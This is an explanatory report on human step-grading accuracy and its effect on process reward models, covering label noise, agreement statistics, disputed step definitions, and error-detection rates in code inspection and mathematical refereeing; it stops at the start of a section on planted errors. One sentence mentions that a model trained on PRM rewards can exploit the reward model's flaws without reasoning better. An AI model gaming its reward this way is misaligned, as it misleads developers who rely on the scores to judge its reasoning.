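# How accurately people grade reasoning steps, and what their mistakes do to process reward models

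## What a step grader does and how a label can be wrong

Step grading means reading a written solution one step at a time and deciding whether the reasoning in each step holds. Mathematics teachers do this when they mark homework. In recent years, AI developers have also paid people to grade the steps of solutions that language models write, so that a second model can learn from the verdicts and then grade new solutions. Each verdict is a step label, usually just "correct" or "incorrect". Papers call the people who give these labels annotators, labellers or raters, and this report calls them all graders.

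Human graders sometimes pass wrong steps, reject correct ones, and disagree with each other about which are which. The resulting wrong and inconsistent labels go into the training data along with the good ones. Researchers still tend to treat human labels as trustworthy, which may be fair in comparison with automatic labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) credits human labels with "high-fidelity signals", and *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes human annotation as high in quality and very expensive.

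### One solution, graded

Take this problem: find the largest real number x for which x³ = 5x² − 6x. Suppose a model writes the following.

1. We want every real x with x³ = 5x² − 6x, and then the largest of them.
2. Moving everything to the left gives x³ − 5x² + 6x = 0.
3. Dividing both sides by x gives x² − 5x + 6 = 0.
4. This factors as (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0.
5. So the solutions of the original equation are x = 2 and x = 3.
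6. The largest is 3.

The final answer is right, so a program that compares only final answers would accept the solution. A step grader has to check each line. Step 1 correctly restates the task, and step 2 correctly rearranges the equation. Step 3 is incorrect, though it looks like routine simplification, because it divides by x when nothing so far rules out x = 0. Zero solves the original equation (both sides equal 0), and the division loses that solution. The final answer is still right only because 0 is smaller than the other solutions, 2 and 3. If the problem had asked for the smallest solution, the same working would have given the wrong answer, 2.

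Step 3 is the first error, meaning the earliest incorrect step in the solution. The steps after it are harder to grade. The algebra in step 4 is flawless. Step 5 is false, since the original equation has three solutions, but a grader could reasonably pass it because it follows from step 4. Many projects avoid this problem by asking graders to mark only the first error. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test set of 3,400 graded solutions, records only the earliest error for this reason, and *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists several other benchmarks with the same rule.

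*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) writes the convention down formally. For a solution of T steps, the label is a number j from 1 to T + 1, which gives the position of the first error, or T + 1 if there is none. In the example T = 6 and j = 3, and a flawless six-step solution would get j = 7. Zheng and colleagues count steps from 0 and write −1 for a flawless solution, so their file would show a 2 for the same mistake. (Anyone merging two datasets should check this first.)

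An error in the steps is a process error, whether or not the final answer is right. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a real example, a model's solution to a grade-school problem. Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread and has sold 20, 15, 12 and 18, for a total of 65, so he is 55 short. The model incorrectly added the sales up to 55 and subtracted that from 120 to get 65. It then treated this remainder as the number of crates sold and subtracted it from 120, so the two mistakes cancelled and the final answer of 55 was correct.

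How often a solution with a right final answer contains a reasoning error depends heavily on the difficulty of the problem. Zheng and colleagues had experts grade solutions by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Among solutions with a right final answer, the experts found a process error in 3.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems; 18.8% on MATH, a harder set that includes competition problems; and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets with Olympiad-level problems. Those models are now old, and the percentages rely on human graders, who can make mistakes, but a right answer was still poor evidence of right reasoning on the hard problems.

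### Misses and false alarms

A grader can mislabel a step by marking an incorrect step correct (a miss) or a correct step incorrect (a false alarm).

| | Grader labels it correct | Grader labels it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Step is correct | Right label: step 2 passes | False alarm: the grader misreads a sign in step 2 and rejects it |
| Step is incorrect | Miss: the division by x in step 3 passes | Right label: the grader catches the division by x |

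Under a first-error rule, the two mistakes produce different numbers of wrong labels. Uesato and colleagues labeled every step before the first error as correct, and that step and everything after it as incorrect. With 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, the six steps above should be labeled 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. A grader who misses the division error in step 3 and accepts every other step produces 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, which has four wrong labels. A grader who rejects step 2 by mistake produces 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, which has only one.

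Other projects discard whatever comes after the first error. In those projects, a grader who wrongly marks step 2 as an error produces one wrong label and stops before reaching the real error in step 3. A grader who misses the error in step 3 goes on to label later steps that the rules would have left blank.

Label noise is the difference between the labels a project collected and the labels a grader who made no mistakes would have given under the same rules.

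### What the labels are for

A process reward model (PRM) predicts whether each step of a solution is correct. Developers usually start with an ordinary language model and train it on step labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the model reads the solution and, at the end of each step, predicts one extra token (a unit of text) that stands for the grader's label. Training raises the probability of whichever label the grader chose, so if graders pass steps like the division by x, the PRM learns to pass them too.

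Lightman and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying its step probabilities. Suppose a PRM gives the six steps above 0.99, 0.99, 0.40, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95. The product is about 0.30. A rival solution that factors x out instead of dividing by it, and gets 0.98 on each of six steps, scores higher, at about 0.89. In their main test, the team generated up to 1,860 solutions per problem and selected the one with the highest PRM score. The selected solution had the right final answer on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems held out of training. Developers can also use PRM scores as rewards when training the model that writes the solutions. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that this is riskier because the model can learn to exploit systematic flaws in the PRM without reasoning any better.

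The cheaper alternative is an outcome reward model, which learns from final answers alone and so needs no step grader. Its training counts the division by x as part of a fully correct solution. Uesato and colleagues found that, on grade-school problems, the choice between step feedback and final-answer feedback had little effect on how often the final answer was right, but more effect on whether the steps were. Their best model trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers had a process error in 12.4% of its right-answer solutions, against 3.8% for their best model that used step feedback. Using a reward model trained only on final answers brought the rate down to 5.5%, so step labels helped but weren't indispensable. On the harder MATH problems, Lightman and colleagues found that the process reward model had a clear advantage even when they judged only final answers. They attributed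 the difference from Uesato's result mainly to having far more step-level data.

One popular way to label steps automatically is to take a solution up to some step, have a model finish it many times, and score the step by the fraction of attempts that reach the known answer. This method would give the bad step 3 an excellent score, because the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 still has 3 as its largest root, and nearly every competent continuation will reach 3. The method therefore misses the kind of error that most needs a human reader. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic labels can still be worse than labels from humans or from a language model acting as judge, although filtering for consensus helps. It describes getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for PRMs.

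OpenAI published PRM800K, the best-known collection of human step labels, in 2023 with the paper by Lightman and colleagues. Hired labellers marked steps as positive, neutral or negative. After filtering, the collection contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. Only 14.2% of the solutions end in a correct answer, because the team mostly showed labellers solutions with wrong answers that its best PRM at the time had rated highly.

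### Measuring agreement

Nobody has a faultless grader to compare against, so projects usually begin by comparing graders with each other. Graders can disagree a lot. The 12.4% that Uesato and colleagues report is an average over two graders. It drops to 2.1% if a solution counts as flawed only when both graders found an error, and rises to 22.8% if an error found by either grader is enough.

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two graders give the same label. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, describes it as the traditional measure. It makes graders look more reliable than they are when one label is much more common than the other. Artstein gives an extreme example from text annotation, in which about 200 of more than 19,000 words belong to the category of interest. Two annotators who each pick out 200 words, with none in common, still agree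 on 98% of the text. Step labels can have the same problem in a milder form, since most steps in most solutions are fine and two graders who pass every step without reading it will agree perfectly.

Cohen's kappa is the standard repair. The statistician Jacob Cohen started from the observation, as McHugh recounts, that people who are merely guessing will still agree some of the time. His coefficient subtracts that part:

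kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the rate expected by chance if two graders used each label as often as these two did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa can also be negative, and for Artstein's two annotators it is just below zero.

Suppose two graders label the same 100 steps. Each rejects 10, and 4 steps are rejected by both. They agree on those 4 and on the 84 steps they both passed, so their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.88. By chance they would both pass a step with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both reject it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so their expected chance agreement, p_e, is 0.82. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. If they had each rejected half of the steps and still agreed on 88, p_e would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.76, so a kappa means little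 unless you know how common errors were in the material.

Kappa works for two graders. Fleiss' kappa is a related measure for larger groups, and Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of graders as well as missing labels. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio argue that weighted, alpha-like coefficients may suit many annotation tasks better, though they concede that their values are even harder to interpret.

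None of these coefficients measures accuracy. If both graders wave the division by x through, they agree, and the label is wrong.

### Why two graders disagree

Suppose one grader rejects step 3 and another passes it. The second grader's label may be an oversight. She knows about dividing by zero, but this was her fortieth solution of the day, and "dividing both sides by x" is a common step. If she saw the line again, she would probably change the label.

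A grader who has never learned that division can lose a solution won't catch the mistake by looking at the line again. She needs help or a replacement. Experts can also lack the knowledge they need when the problems are harder. Zheng and colleagues recruited graders with doctoral-level mathematics, who still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve an Olympiad problem, and their labeling became slower and less accurate. The team then gave them reference solutions.

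Errors from haste and errors from ignorance can look identical. Uesato and colleagues reviewed the work of graders who often disagreed with other graders, and found that those graders had typically made errors. This finding doesn't show whether haste or ignorance caused the errors, and the two need different remedies.

Another grader may notice the problem with step 3 and still pass it. She reasons that the division does no harm in this question, because zero can't be the largest solution if 2 is also a solution. Her math is correct, but she is applying a different standard of what counts as an error. Her decision doesn't clearly violate the instructions that Uesato and colleagues gave their graders, which asked for the first step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The solver can reach the correct answer, 3, without undoing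 the division. Whether step 3 states something incorrect depends on whether the grader reads it as a claim about every solution of the equation or only about the largest one.

In a real example from the same paper, a model added up the sea creatures that two friends had caught, got 32, left a blank step, and gave 32 as its final answer. A grader marked the blank step as an error, but the researchers write that they would have called the solution correct. Neither rereading the solution nor being better at mathematics would settle this disagreement. It's unclear whether it even counts as label noise, because a perfect grader can only follow the rules, and if the rules don't mention blank steps, there is no correct label to compare with.

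## Deciding what counts as an error in a step

Uesato's team and their grader disagreed about the blank step because nobody had written a rule for blank steps. A project can add that rule in one sentence. Other disputed cases, which turn up in almost any large batch of solutions, are harder to write rules for. Two graders can disagree about one of these without either having made a mistake.

### The labels in PRM800K

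Lightman and colleagues define PRM800K's positive, neutral and negative labels differently in the main text of their paper and in an appendix on the labelling instructions.

| Label | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Correct and reasonable | Meets every condition for neutral and also makes progress towards the solution |
| Neutral | Ambiguous: for example, subtly misleading, or a poor suggestion that is still technically valid | Appropriate in context, reasonable, correct, and with only computations that are easy to verify |
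| Negative | Incorrect or unreasonable | Everything else |

A first step that only restates the problem is positive under the main text, because it's correct and reasonable, but neutral under the appendix, because it makes no progress. A subtly misleading step is neutral under the main text and probably negative under the appendix, because it's hard to call a misleading step reasonable. The appendix is presumably closer to what the graders worked from, but a "neutral" label in the dataset can still mean either that a step is fine but makes no progress or that it is dubious.

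Under the appendix's rules, a true step can also be negative, because neutral and positive steps must be easy to verify. "So 17⁵ = 1,419,857" is correct, but few people can easily check it in their heads, and whether a calculator makes it easy is up to the grader. A PRM trained on these labels therefore learns to predict whether a step is true, sensible and easy to check, rather than only whether it is true, which may well be what a developer wants.

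The team allowed neutral labels so that it could put off deciding how to treat ambiguous steps, and it later tried both options in its main test. When it scored each solution by multiplying the step scores, counting neutral as positive gave the 78.2% accuracy mentioned earlier, and counting it as negative gave 77.4%. When it scored each solution by its worst step instead, the figures were 77.6% and 77.8%, respectively. So the choice hardly mattered for picking right answers on MATH problems. It could matter more to someone who cares about the steps themselves, which this test didn't check.

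### Six steps that careful graders dispute

Suppose a solution leaves a gap by stating, without proof, that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. The statement is true because n³ − n is the product of three consecutive whole numbers, which always include a multiple of 3 and at least one even number. One grader fills in that argument herself and passes the step. Another thinks the solver skipped the only part worth checking. The PRM800K definitions require computations to be easy to verify, but they don't specify how large a leap in an argument is acceptable.

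Counting every gap as an error wouldn't work. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos point out in *How mathematicians obtain conviction* that most proofs by mathematicians have substantial gaps, and they cite an argument by Fallis that neither the author nor any reader has ever filled some of them. How much a reader is willing to fill in also depends on who she thinks wrote the proof. In interviews that Weber and colleagues describe, six of eight mathematicians said the author would affect how they read an argument. One said he would work hard to justify every step in a friend's proof but was less inclined to do so for a student's. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* tested this with nine mathematicians and six arguments, and found that verdicts on identical arguments shifted with the supposed author. Unless their instructions settle it, graders of model-written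 solutions have to decide for themselves whether to treat the model as a colleague or as a student.

A theorem cited without proof raises a similar problem. "By Dirichlet's theorem, infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4" is true and would be acceptable in many solutions. But if the exercise is to prove that there are infinitely many such primes, the citation replaces the whole solution. Neither version of the PRM800K definitions mentions citations. This omission matters little for MATH problems, which mostly ask for a final answer, but it is serious for a project that grades proofs.

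A step can also be true and lead nowhere, such as "Adding 7 to both sides gives x³ + 7 = 5x² − 6x + 7". The appendix handles this case fairly well by treating the step as neutral, since it is correct and easy to verify but makes no progress. Early in the project, a solution could continue from a neutral step when no positive one was available, and solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made no progress. However, graders can't always tell whether a step makes progress. One solution in the paper rewrites t² + 2t as (t + 1)² − 1, which appears to make no progress until the next line uses it to isolate (t + 1)². A grader who reads in order has to guess whether such a step will be useful or look ahead.

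Some steps are valid only if an earlier error is accepted, like step 5 of the solution to x³ = 5x² − 6x. Lightman and colleagues show a model trying to find the odd number t between 0 and 23 for which t(t + 2) leaves remainder 1 on division by 23. Midway, the model wrongly replaces t(t − 21) with t(1 − 21). It then notes that t must not be a multiple of 23, divides both sides by t, and concludes that t = 1. The division is valid, but the line it starts from is false because of the earlier replacement.

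The first-error rule settles this case. In most of PRM800K, which follows this rule, grading ended as soon as the grader marked a step negative. Lightman and colleagues wanted a straightforward comparison with training on final answers. They also wanted to keep the labeling effort similar, since deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake.

The rule throws some information away. At the end of the same solution, the model checks its answer and declares that 1 × 3 leaves remainder 1 on division by 23, which is a fresh mistake that no grader would reach. The rule also makes a lot depend on where exactly the first error is. Just before the false substitution, the model remarks that t(t − 21) "looks simpler" because it is a difference of two multiples of t. Lightman and colleagues call this justification strange, though their PRM let it pass. A grader who rejects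 the remark as unreasonable stops there and never labels the real mistake on the next line. (Models that make an error and then correct it cause further trouble, mostly in long chains of thought.)

Sometimes the problem is ambiguous. Asked how many even numbers there are between 2 and 10, a solver writes "They are 4, 6 and 8." That is right only if "between" excludes the endpoints. PRM800K's graders saw the correct final answer because the researchers thought it could help them clear up their own misunderstandings. They saw no worked solution because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one path. If the official answer is 5, a grader knows which reading the problem's author intended and has grounds to reject the step. Another grader may still think the solver's reading was sensible and choose neutral. When both readings lead to the same final answer, seeing it doesn't show graders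 which reading was intended.

A solver who wants to add 2 and 3 and multiply the result by 4 may write "2 + 3 = 5 × 4 = 20". Read literally, this means that 2 + 3 equals 20, but the intended calculation is clear and its result is right. Both PRM800K definitions require a positive step to be correct, so the label depends on whether the grader judges the notation or the reasoning behind it. A project could tell graders to forgive slips that do no harm later in the solution, but they would then have to read the later steps before labelling this one.

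### Do mathematicians share a standard?

Mathematicians are a natural choice to settle these cases, but the evidence that they agree about proofs is more mixed than their reputation suggests. Weber and colleagues quote one confident claim of agreement, that "all agree that something is either a proof or it isn't".

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. The researchers then gave those who had accepted the proof a reason that others had raised for rejecting it, and most didn't change their verdict. You would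 expect readers who had merely overlooked a flaw to change their minds on seeing it. Some may just have been reluctant to back down, but that wouldn't explain why pure and applied mathematicians differed in the first place. Inglis and colleagues conclude that contemporary mathematicians don't have a single standard of validity. *Rigor in Context*, an essay in the Canadian Mathematical Society's CMS Notes, makes the broader claim that standards of rigour seem to depend on the subfield, the place and the period.

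Mathematicians can also disagree about very short arguments. Weber (2008) describes an exercise in which Selden and Selden, both research mathematicians, asked students to judge several attempts to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. The Seldens considered one attempt, which they called "the real thing", transparently valid and another, "the gap", invalid. Two later studies gave both arguments to a total of 20 mathematicians. According to Weber and colleagues, only 14 accepted "the real thing" and only 12 rejected "the gap". The group is small, and the counts don't separate differences in standards from misreading. Still, a project shouldn't assume that hiring mathematicians will eliminate disagreements.

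Mathematicians seem to disagree mostly about unusual arguments. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments qualified as a proof. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they regarded both as atypical and knew that many colleagues might not share their judgment. They strongly agreed that the typical proofs, which used standard methods of inference, were valid.

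I take the reply to be right about most of what step graders read, which is routine algebra and standard inference.

Graders agree less about borderline material. Weber and Czocher found consensus that good, ordinary proofs were good, but graders who share that consensus can still disagree about whether a particular gap is too wide. Disagreements can also come from oversights rather than differing standards, as most did in the Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of graded model-written proofs.

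### Asking a stronger model to decide

Another option is to give the disputed cases to a stronger model. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tried this on a small scale. Grayzel used a benchmark of 1,000 attempted proofs of Olympiad-style problems. Each proof had a grade from 0 to 7 from a human expert, and a 6 or 7 counted as a pass. A panel of three inexpensive models graded the same proofs and passed a proof only if all three models did.

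The panel and the human disagreed on 121 proofs. Grayzel sampled 40 of them and had GPT-5.5, a stronger model than any on the panel, grade them again without access to the earlier grades. Its grade matched the human's in 22 cases and the panel's in 18. It matched the human's on 15 of the 25 proofs that only the panel had passed, and on 7 of the 15 that only the human had passed. With a sample of 40, the true share of matches with the human could plausibly be from about 40% to 69%, so the result is compatible with an even split.

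Grayzel reports that the model's explanations typically reconstructed the argument, accepted its broad outline, and then based the verdict on one technical judgment, such as whether a solver may cite a classical theorem without proof at Olympiad standard. Reading the solution more carefully doesn't settle that question, because the theorem is true and the solver may have applied it perfectly. The answer depends on the competition's conventions and on how strictly the grader applies them. A model can be much better at mathematics than the human grader without knowing any more about those conventions, so its ruling is one more opinion under the same incomplete rule. The benchmark does have a marking scheme for each problem, but Grayzel didn't give the schemes to the models. The models might have settled more of the disputes with them, but that improvement would have come from the written rules.

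The grading scale also caused some of the disagreement. The models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. Of the 45 proofs that the panel passed and the human failed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. To grade such a proof as mostly right but with a gap, a model had to round down to 1 or up to 6, which is a pass. When GPT-5.5 agreed with the human that such a proof should fail, it gave a 0 or 1, on average 2.9 points away from the human's grade. Grayzel treats the exercise as indicative only, and concludes that the disputes aren't mostly clear-cut mistakes by the panel.

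### What better instructions can fix

Clearer instructions can remove much of the disagreement. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a test set for models that judge answers to questions about images. Three experts, each paid $250 an hour, judged each response. On mathematics questions, they had to say whether the whole response was correct, including its intermediate reasoning.

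In pilot rounds, all three experts gave the same verdict on correctness only 61% of the time. The team then refined the instructions, mainly by asking the experts to focus on major errors and omissions. Including omissions meant that a mathematical solution with logical gaps could fail even if nothing in it was strictly false. The team specified major errors because some experts had been flagging matters that nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the image didn't show which. The team also described what a major error looked like in image recognition, reasoning and factual knowledge. After these changes, all three experts agreed 75% of the time.

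The share of responses that split the three experts fell from 39% to 25%. With two possible verdicts, any split is two against one, so one of the three pairs still agrees. The average agreement rate between two experts therefore rose from 74% to about 83%. These experts were expensive from the start, which suggests that much of their early disagreement came from understanding the task differently.

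Yasunaga and colleagues compare pilot rounds with the final instructions, so practice may account for some of the gain in agreement. They measured verdicts on whole responses, many of which weren't mathematical, so the effect on single steps could be larger or smaller. Agreement can also rise because graders report fewer errors. If the instructions tell graders to ignore minor errors, they will agree more about responses that contain them, but the labels will no longer record those errors. That's fine for some projects, but one that wants its PRM to catch small algebra slips before they grow would lose labels it needs.

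The experts still disagreed on a quarter of the responses. Some disagreements were probably due to oversights, and others may have been legitimate differences of opinion that no reasonable amount of rewriting would remove.

### Recording the disagreement that remains

A project can have graders mark each error as fatal, minor or cosmetic. This suits gaps and slips of notation, where graders often see the same flaw but differ over how much it matters. Two graders who would split over "2 + 3 = 5 × 4 = 20" on a yes-or-no label might both call it cosmetic. Whoever uses the labels can then decide which levels count as errors. However, graders can also disagree about which level an error belongs to, and the levels help only if they are kept until the labels are used. Grayzel's human graders could give a 4 or a 5, but the pass mark made both count as fails.

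An "uncertain" label suits ambiguous problems and steps that a grader can't follow. PRM800K's neutral label covers some of these cases, but it also covers true steps that lead nowhere. A grader can be certain that adding 7 to both sides is pointless, but someone who later finds a neutral label on that step can't tell whether the grader doubted the mathematics or thought the step was unhelpful. Separate labels would avoid this ambiguity with little extra work. Tired graders might use "uncertain" to avoid hard steps, so a project should track how often each grader chooses it.

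The third choice is to keep every grader's verdict. Yasunaga and colleagues took the majority view on correctness, which makes a two-to-one vote look the same as a unanimous one. Storing all three verdicts preserves the difference and lets later users apply a strict or lenient rule without paying for new labels. This doesn't mean a PRM can make good use of split verdicts in training. Keeping the distribution is also expensive, since several people have to grade every step, and the reason for a split isn't clear from the votes alone. One grader may have missed the division by x while the other two caught it, or all three could have seen it and disagreed about whether it mattered. A short written reason next to each rejection would usually distinguish these cases.

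## Detection rates in mathematical refereeing and software code inspection

Clear rules don't help a grader who fails to see the mistake in a step. Two older practices offer some evidence of how often to expect this when planning a project. Programmers read each other's code for defects before running it, and referees read papers before journals publish them. Both groups are usually skilled, and people have tried to count the errors they miss.

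### Code inspection

In 1976, Fagan of IBM described the classic procedure, a formal inspection in five stages, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. The team starts with an overview of the program, and each member then studies the documents alone. Next, they meet to look for errors while one of them, usually the coder, paraphrases the material aloud, covering every piece of logic at least once. The programmer responsible then fixes the errors, and a moderator checks that every problem has been resolved.

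A good-sized team has four members: the moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester. The moderator should be a competent programmer, preferably from an unrelated project. Members prepare with checklists of clues and a ranked list of the error types found in recent inspections, because in Fagan's experience people have to be taught or prompted to find errors effectively. The meeting is only for finding errors, so members don't discuss how to fix them unless the fix is obvious. They stop after two hours, when most teams start to miss more errors.

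Fagan defines an error as any condition that makes the program malfunction or keeps it from producing the results specified beforehand. This definition leaves much less to argue about than "reasonable" or "easy to verify", because someone can usually run the program to check.

Code inspection is slow. Fagan's planning figures for systems programming are 125 lines of code an hour for preparation and 150 an hour in the meeting. If all four team members keep to these rates, they spend about three and a half minutes in total on each line, before any fixes.

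Fagan measures an inspection's results by dividing the number of errors it found by the number in the product beforehand. Nobody knows the second number, so in practice it is the number of errors eventually found. He gives a figure for each of two projects, a piece of systems programming and a COBOL program of 4,439 statements that two programmers wrote for the insurer Aetna. Three to five people took part in each inspection of the COBOL program.

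| | Systems programming | Aetna's program |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of code preparation, lines an hour | 125 (planning figure) | 709 |
| Pace of code inspection meeting, lines an hour | 150 (planning figure) | 539 |
| Share of known errors found by the design and code inspections together | About two thirds | 82% |

The team that read faster found more. Speed could still reduce detection, since this comparison covers only two projects and systems code is harder to read than an ordinary business application. But reading pace alone isn't enough to predict a detection rate.

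The 82% is also a kind of upper limit, because it counts only the errors that someone found. Aetna's inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, unit testing found another 8, and nobody reported any more in acceptance testing or the first six months of use. If another 10 per thousand had gone unnoticed, the true share would have been 68%. Fagan warns that the results depend on many factors and don't represent every situation.

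Once a team has a rate it trusts, it can use it to estimate what remains. In Fagan's example, an inspection that catches half of all errors finds ten in a module, so about ten more are probably still there. A step-labelling project could do the same sum for its misses, if it knew its graders' rate. (One way to estimate that rate is from how much two readers' findings overlap.)

The procedure seems to matter. Fagan compared inspections with walk-throughs, which are looser meetings led by the code's author, without a trained moderator or a checklist. In equivalent testing afterwards, the inspected sample had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than the walk-through sample. The comparison doesn't show which part of the procedure made the difference.

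Fagan counted the defects that whole teams found, so his figures also reveal little about how much individual readers differ. He may also have credited the wrong stage of inspection. He thought that reading alone turned up fewer errors than the meeting did, but Tian (2007), in *Software Quality Engineering*, reports that in Fagan inspections individual preparation detects most defects and meetings mainly consolidate them. If Tian is right, that's encouraging for step grading, where people usually work alone. A single reader would still find fewer defects than a team of four, because people who prepare separately won't all find the same ones.

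Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems by applying different methods to the same kind of programs. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) compared code reading with functional testing, which checks a running program against what it is supposed to do, and structural testing, which tries to run every statement in the program at least once. The participants were 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students, according to the version that Boehm, Rombach and colleagues (2005) reprinted.

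Code reading detected about 80% more faults an hour than testing, according to IfSQ's *Inspection is 80% faster than testing*, a short summary that draws on this experiment and a later article about inspections. *A comparison of software verification techniques*, from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, describes a controlled experiment with the same three methods, in which code reading detected the most errors at the lowest cost and structural testing was the least effective. The two accounts describe such similar designs that they may share data, so it would be rash to count them as separate confirmations.

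These comparisons support paying people to read code, but they don't show what share of faults readers miss. Readers could find 80% more faults an hour than testers and still miss most of them.

Later researchers asked whether reviewers could search more systematically. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta used professional reviewers to repeat an earlier experiment. The reviewers inspected requirements specifications, which describe what a program should do and are closer to ordinary prose than code is. Reviewers of such documents usually use either a checklist or no particular method. Porter and Votta object that both leave every reviewer searching unsystematically, a less favorable view of checklists than Fagan's.

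Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, report universal agreement that inspection works, but they think its economics are uncertain and describe a "disturbing pattern" in how people had evaluated inspection methods. A step-labelling project also has to establish both whether its grading works and whether it is economical, since graders who find more errors may still cost more than the extra labels are worth.

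### What mathematical referees check

Referees in mathematics often don't try to check every step, although their work seems closer to step grading because they follow a chain of reasoning and have to decide whether it holds.

Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, sent a questionnaire to 27 editors of mathematics journals and got 13 replies. Of the 11 editors who answered a question about checking proofs, six thought a referee should check all proofs in detail and five thought a referee should check some of them. One of the six added that, to be reasonable, they were happy with a referee who checked only some in detail. The editors' estimates of how long a referee should spend on correctness ranged from 5 to 80 hours, which is 15 minutes to 4 hours a page for a 20-page paper.

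Asked what percentage of referees do a good job of checking correctness, the editors gave an average of 52.3%. It is tempting to use this as a detection rate, but it's an impression, from a handful of people, of how many referees are conscientious. A conscientious referee can miss an error, and the editor will usually never know. (The average was 61.3% at top journals and 42.5% at middling ones, which might reflect better referees or just more confident editors.)

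Referees miss some errors because they don't look for them. Geist and colleagues also describe how refereeing works, drawing partly on Löwe's experience as an author, referee and editor. An editor typically asks a single referee, who gets a deadline and few other instructions. Some mathematicians consider correctness the author's problem. One admits, in an interview they quote, that with a 50-page paper by someone famous and other work waiting, there is a tendency to believe that it is correct. An editor in the survey said that almost nothing needs checking when the author is well known.

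Referees in mathematical fields agree with each other fairly well. Geist and colleagues studied conferences, where several people review each submission, because a journal with a single referee has no second verdict to compare. They sorted the verdicts into accept, borderline and reject, and calculated a version of Cohen's kappa that counts a disagreement by one category as half a disagreement. The one mathematics conference had a kappa of 0.78, and seven conferences in theoretical computer science, where the main results are also theorems, ranged from 0.20 to 0.56. Two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences averaged 0.13.

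That agreement is about whole papers, though, and referees also judge whether a paper is new and interesting. At the computer science conferences, referees could submit a report saying they hadn't checked the details.

Greiffenhagen studied the same process through 95 interviews with journal editors. The resulting article, *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, notes that mathematicians know the published literature contains many mistakes, and that it is surprisingly difficult to work out whether an argument is a proof. It cites the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought that finding a mistake in an ordinary proof could take as much insight and luck as finding the proof itself, and could sometimes take decades.

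In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2022) made a small attempt to count the mistakes that get past referees. He used reviews of published papers by the algebraist George Bergman, one of the few reviewers for *Mathematical Reviews* who read the papers carefully. Lamport judged that 28 of Bergman's 84 reviews reported a serious error, meaning an incorrect statement in a proof or result that the paper's author had believed and couldn't easily correct. In 11 of those 28 papers, a stated result was itself wrong.

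One reader chose the papers in the sample, all from one field and mostly on ring theory, and Lamport decided which errors were serious. He had gone through the first 51 reviews about 25 years earlier and found 17 with errors. He found 17 again the second time, but he had classed one borderline case as harmless to get the same total.

Even if a third of published papers do contain a serious error, we can't calculate the referees' detection rate without knowing how many of the submitted manuscripts were flawed. If a third of manuscripts are flawed and the referees catch none of them, a third of the published papers are flawed. If 60 of every 100 manuscripts are flawed and the referees catch and reject 40 of those, the journal publishes 40 sound papers and 20 flawed ones, so a third are again flawed, even though the referees caught two thirds of the flawed manuscripts. Bergman must have missed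 some errors too, and nobody knows how many.

Published corrections are even less useful for this purpose. Lamport found only one other paper with relevant data, by Joseph Grcar in 2013, which looked at how often mathematics papers receive a published erratum or corrigendum. Grcar states that few errors are reported that way, so a low rate of corrections may not mean that papers contain few errors.

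Individual cases are easier to document. *Errata for ring theory literature*, an online list, includes J. Lawrence's "A countable self-injective ring is quasi-Frobenius", which appeared in the *Proceedings of the American Mathematical Society* in 1977 and needed an erratum in 1979. Lamport reports a more worrying case, in which Bergman found that two of the first 51 papers had false theorems that relied on results from two other papers, where he had also found errors. Referees had missed both the original errors and the false theorems that other mathematicians built on them.

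There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers planted a known number of errors in mathematics papers, sent the papers to journal referees, and counted how many errors the referees found. Any detection rate quoted for mathematical refereeing is therefore a guess or a figure borrowed from another field.

### Planted errors in medical papers

Medical editors have run that experiment. The *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) took papers, deliberately damaged them, and sent them to its own reviewers.

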